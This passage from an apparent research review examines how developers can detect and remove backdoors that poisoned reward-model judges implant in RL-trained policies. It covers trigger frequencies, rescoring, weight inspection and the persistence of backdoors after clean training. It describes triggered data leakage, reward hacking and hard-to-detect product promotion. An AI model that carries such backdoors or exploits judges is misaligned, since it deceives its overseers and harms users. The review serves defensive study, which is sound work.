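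Reward models can also check each other's data. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models together, and each filters probable mistakes out of the preference pairs the other has selected. With 40% noise in the data, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. As with Coste's ensembles, success against noisy labels is little evidence of protection against coordinated poison. If both models have learned from the same attacker's examples, neither is likely to flag those examples as mistakes. A model trained on other contributors' data would be more likely to flag them, so this review might work better if the developer first split the data by contributor. The paper's noise experiments do not test this.

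## Clean judges kept out of training

A clean held-out judge, unlike the judges on a panel, takes no part in the reward. The developer can use it to test the finished policy on new prompts or to rescore answers the policy wrote during training. It can also supply the reward in a further round of training, but it is then no longer held out. All three uses depend on the prompts including the trigger and on the clean judge marking down the target behaviour.

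### Testing the finished policy

If a share f of test prompts contains the trigger and the developer draws N of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one with the trigger is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If one in 10,000 prompts contains the trigger, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. If the trigger is a secret string that nobody would type by accident, a larger test doesn't help.

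The policy must then show the target behaviour, and the judge must give it a low score for that behaviour. If each happens half the time, the chance of getting at least one such score falls from 63% to 22%. That score would be one of 10,000, many of which would be low for ordinary reasons.

The value of f also depends on where the test prompts come from. The phrase "before the weekend" may be common in real purchasing requests but absent from a set of exam questions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the probability of a rare behaviour only under a stated distribution of prompts.

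Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that small tests can miss behaviour that appears once a model answers billions of requests. A trigger that occurs in one prompt per million has a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 prompts, but a billion requests would contain it about a thousand times. Jones and colleagues measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Backdoors are hard to forecast this way, because prompts without the trigger may give no sign of how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

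Ordinary tests can fail to reveal a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain small models, then trained them on clean data to carry out command-line tasks. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur naturally. Given 32 tries at each triggered prompt, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of the prompts. The poisoned models matched unpoisoned ones in general ability. On a standard test set of command-line tasks, they issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples, so a clean judge reading those answers would have had no backdoor behavior to penalize.

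### Rescoring the answers from training

When the trigger is in the prompt, the training data is a better place to look for a backdoor than a test set. A test set may lack the trigger, but a policy can learn a backdoor from its judge only if some training prompts contain the trigger. If 0.5% of 10,000 training prompts contain it, a clean judge could disagree with the backdoored one on 50 prompts. This comparison requires the developer to have saved the answers and their scores. It may miss a backdoor that the policy had before this training, because that backdoor's trigger need not be in these prompts.

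The average difference between the two judges' scores would hide those 50 cases. Suppose the backdoored judge adds its bonus of 0.3 for praising the company, the clean judge adds nothing, and the two otherwise differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With one answer per prompt, the expected gaps are:

| Triggered answers with praise | Average gap, all 10,000 prompts | Average gap, 50 triggered prompts |
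|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0001 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.0008 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.0015 | 0.30 |
| Typical variation by chance | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Even when every triggered answer contains the praise, the gap between the judges across all prompts is smaller than its chance variation, but the gap on the triggered prompts is about ten times its chance variation. The developer doesn't know the trigger phrase, but can group the prompts by every phrase they contain and compare the judges within each group. In a search through 100,000 phrases, chance alone would seldom produce a gap above 0.14 in any group of 50 prompts. The gap on the triggered prompts would exceed 0.14 once about half of their answers contained the praise, so answers from late in training are the most useful.

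Several recent studies have compared a training judge with an outside one, although none of them looked for a trigger. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the training judge and a held-out judge grade the same answers to a separate medical benchmark every 20 training steps. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The researchers look for the two scores moving apart over time. They don't interpret the size of the gap, because a judge that is always stricter would create one without any reward hacking. A rare trigger would hardly move either average, so a developer would need to plot both scores for each group of prompts.

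*SeekJudge* (2026) made the comparison on every training answer from computer-use agents, with a rule-based program as the second judge. With one reward model as the training judge, the share of answers that passed rose by 30.1 points over 75 steps according to that model, but by only 5.1 points according to the program. With two other training judges, the program did not confirm 4.2 and 2.9 points of the rise.

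*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the study that most closely resembles a planted bonus. The researchers added 0.5 to a clean judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and recorded the scores with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. They used the average gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers to date the start of the exploitation to between steps 68 and 478. But the bonus applied to every prompt. If it had applied to only 0.5% of them, the average gap could never have exceeded 0.0025. The two scores also differed only by the bonus, whereas real judges disagree for many other reasons.

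### False alarms from honest disagreement

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families disagreed on about 12% of items. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would produce about 1,200 disagreements unrelated to a backdoor. If the clean judge also objected to all 50 triggered answers, only 4% of the disagreements would come from the backdoor, and someone reading them in random order could easily miss the pattern. Grouping the items by phrase would make it obvious, because the trigger phrase's group would contain 50 disagreements when about six would be expected. If disagreements were independent, a group of 50 would contain 20 or more only about once in two million.

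Honest disagreements are not independent, however. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several training judges with a panel of three stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit for 10.3% of the grading criteria on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts. A phrase that is common in science questions could therefore look suspicious without any backdoor. The developer could delete the phrase from the prompt and ask the training judge to score the same answer again. The extra credit would disappear if the phrase had triggered a backdoor, but not if the judges simply disagreed about science. This check works for "before the weekend", but deleting a trigger such as "How" would change the question.

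Restricting the comparison to what the policy has recently learned also removes some false alarms. Mahmoud and his co-authors counted only criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and called the credit wrong only if all three outside judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the wrong share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With a much better judge, it showed no upward trend but still ranged from 15% to 28% across the two subjects. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks at cases where the training reward was higher for the trained model's answer than for the earlier model's. Either restriction would focus the comparison on answers that a bonus might have helped.

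The groups can also be kinds of answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) sorts bad answers into families and measures how often a judge accepts answers from each family. If a family makes up 4% of a policy's answers and the judge accepts 10% of those, the policy gets about one undeserved reward per step in that paper's setup, or 300 over the run. The policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge after a similar number of undeserved rewards. A policy can therefore learn to write a harmful kind of answer even when the judge rejects most answers of that kind.

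Some evidence suggests that examining flagged prompts together can expose a trigger even when individual flags are unreliable. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its better answers mentioned "AI" and its worse ones did not. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters. The test flagged 50 prompts, compared with two for an ordinary model, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you". The test's false-positive rate was 56%.

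Cost limits how much a developer can rescore. Yang's held-out judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so using it on even 5% of the answers would double the cost of scoring. A random 5% of the prompts would include only about two or three of the 50 triggered ones. Rescoring the answer the training judge scored highest in each group of eight would cover every prompt and add 2.5 times the original scoring cost. This would often catch answers that received a bonus, because a bonus tends to push an answer to the top of its group.

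### Retraining the policy with a clean reward

A developer who suspects a backdoor might hope that further training with an honest reward would remove it. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that handled simulated customer-service requests. The model had learned, from a fine-tuning dataset with 5% poisoned examples, to leak customers' data when a trigger appeared. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them:

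| Training | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The reward was clean but could not correct the backdoor. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so the model never leaked data in a run that the program scored. Correcting the backdoor would have required both adding the trigger to the tasks and penalizing the leak, because the model could leak the data and still earn full marks for completing the task.

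The backdoor in this experiment came from supervised fine-tuning. A backdoor learned from a judge's scores may be weaker, as the blurred results of the early poisoning experiments suggest, and might fade more easily, though this experiment doesn't settle that.

Backdoors weakened by clean fine-tuning can also survive later reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), three programming models began with an attack success rate of 100%. Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples reduced it to 8%, 20% and 7%, and GRPO with a reward for fixing software faults left it at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts, so the one-point changes are not meaningful. In Hu's experiment, the largest model's rate was 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO on safety preferences and 92.7% after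 GRPO.

These results extend an older finding from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to insert security flaws into code when a trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, the behaviour survived PPO with a preference model that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration it became slightly more common, which Hubinger's team thought could be noise or a result of improved ability. Rewarding good behaviour in general, rather than only task completion, therefore does not guarantee that training will remove a backdoor.

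Even a clean judge that is shown the trigger and gives the behaviour low scores may correct it slowly. If the policy shows the behaviour in 99.7% of triggered answers, only about 2.4% of groups of eight contain an answer without it. In the other groups, the judge lowers all eight scores together, and GRPO cancels this shared reduction when it subtracts the group's average. With 50 triggered prompts, only about one group per pass is useful for correcting the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers to triggered prompts avoids this problem because the policy doesn't have to produce a good answer first, but the developer has to know the trigger.

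If the backdoor came only from the judge, the safest repair is to discard the policy and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the bad judge was first used, this time with a clean judge. This also keeps the backdoored policy from becoming the reference model. *ARES* (2026) follows a similar order for accidental failures. It uses a separate judge to find harmful answers, repairs the reward model, and then trains the policy against the repaired model.

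### How to show that a judge is clean

The calculation for testing a policy also applies to a judge. A developer can give the judge 10,000 prompts with known good and bad answers and still miss a rare trigger. Agreement with other judges on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a judge is clean, since Tong and colleagues found that their strongest rare-word attack hardly changed it. Kim and Choi propose a check to run before training, but it covers only the dispositions that the developer thinks to name.

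Inspecting the weights does not require guessing the trigger. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. When Boisvert's team tried this on their backdoored agents, the method caught every triggered case but also flagged 97% of ordinary customer-service tasks and 100% of ordinary web tasks. They blame the data used to set the normal range, which differed from the real tasks. A developer with more representative data might do better. The method would still miss a backdoor in the base model, because the backdoor would already be there before fine-tuning.

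A judge's history is therefore better evidence than its test results. The held-out judge should have a different base model and different preference data from the training judge, and nobody should be able to alter both judges. A held-out judge with a different backdoor can still be used for rescoring. It would disagree with the training judge about unearned praise on the 50 triggered prompts, provided it normally objects to such praise.

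A held-out judge should also have different instructions from the training judge. In one of Mahmoud's experiments, strong judges that graded against the training criteria preferred the trained policy to the untrained model, while strong judges without those criteria preferred the untrained model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness. A held-out judge that uses the training judge's instructions will miss whatever they leave out. If an insider has altered those instructions, it may also favor the insider's hidden aim.

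### Behaviour that an honest judge accepts

Some policies learn to deceive judges they never trained against, as the invented rules that fooled GPT-4.1 showed. But an attacker may not need deception if the target behaviour is acceptable. Hahm's experiments show this most clearly. The planted link was in the policy, whose better answers tended to contain the keyword, and the judges did not favour the keyword itself. When two answers differed in little except the word "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time.

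PPO raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%, and GPT-4.1 increasingly preferred the policy's answers to the original ones, so testing would have shown an improvement. Rescoring the answers with other reward models would have turned up few disagreements, because four outside models also gave higher scores to answers containing the keyword, though none favoured the word in itself. When the researchers used those models to choose the best of up to 16 answers, the keyword became more common. The same method with reward models trained on the policy's own answers also increased promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

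Retraining on fresh judgments from GPT-4.1 didn't help for several rounds. In the second and third rounds, the keyword spread about as fast as in the first. By the fifth, it spread much more slowly, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

The link with quality was essential, since the keyword did not spread when answers with and without it were about equally good. One way for a developer to separate praise from quality is to remove only the praise from an answer and ask a clean judge to compare the two versions, but the developer has to suspect the praise first. Counting how often the policy mentions a company can raise that suspicion without anyone judging the answers. If the policy mentions one company far more often than its reference model does, and mainly on prompts that contain "before the weekend", the pattern is visible even when every answer deserves its score.
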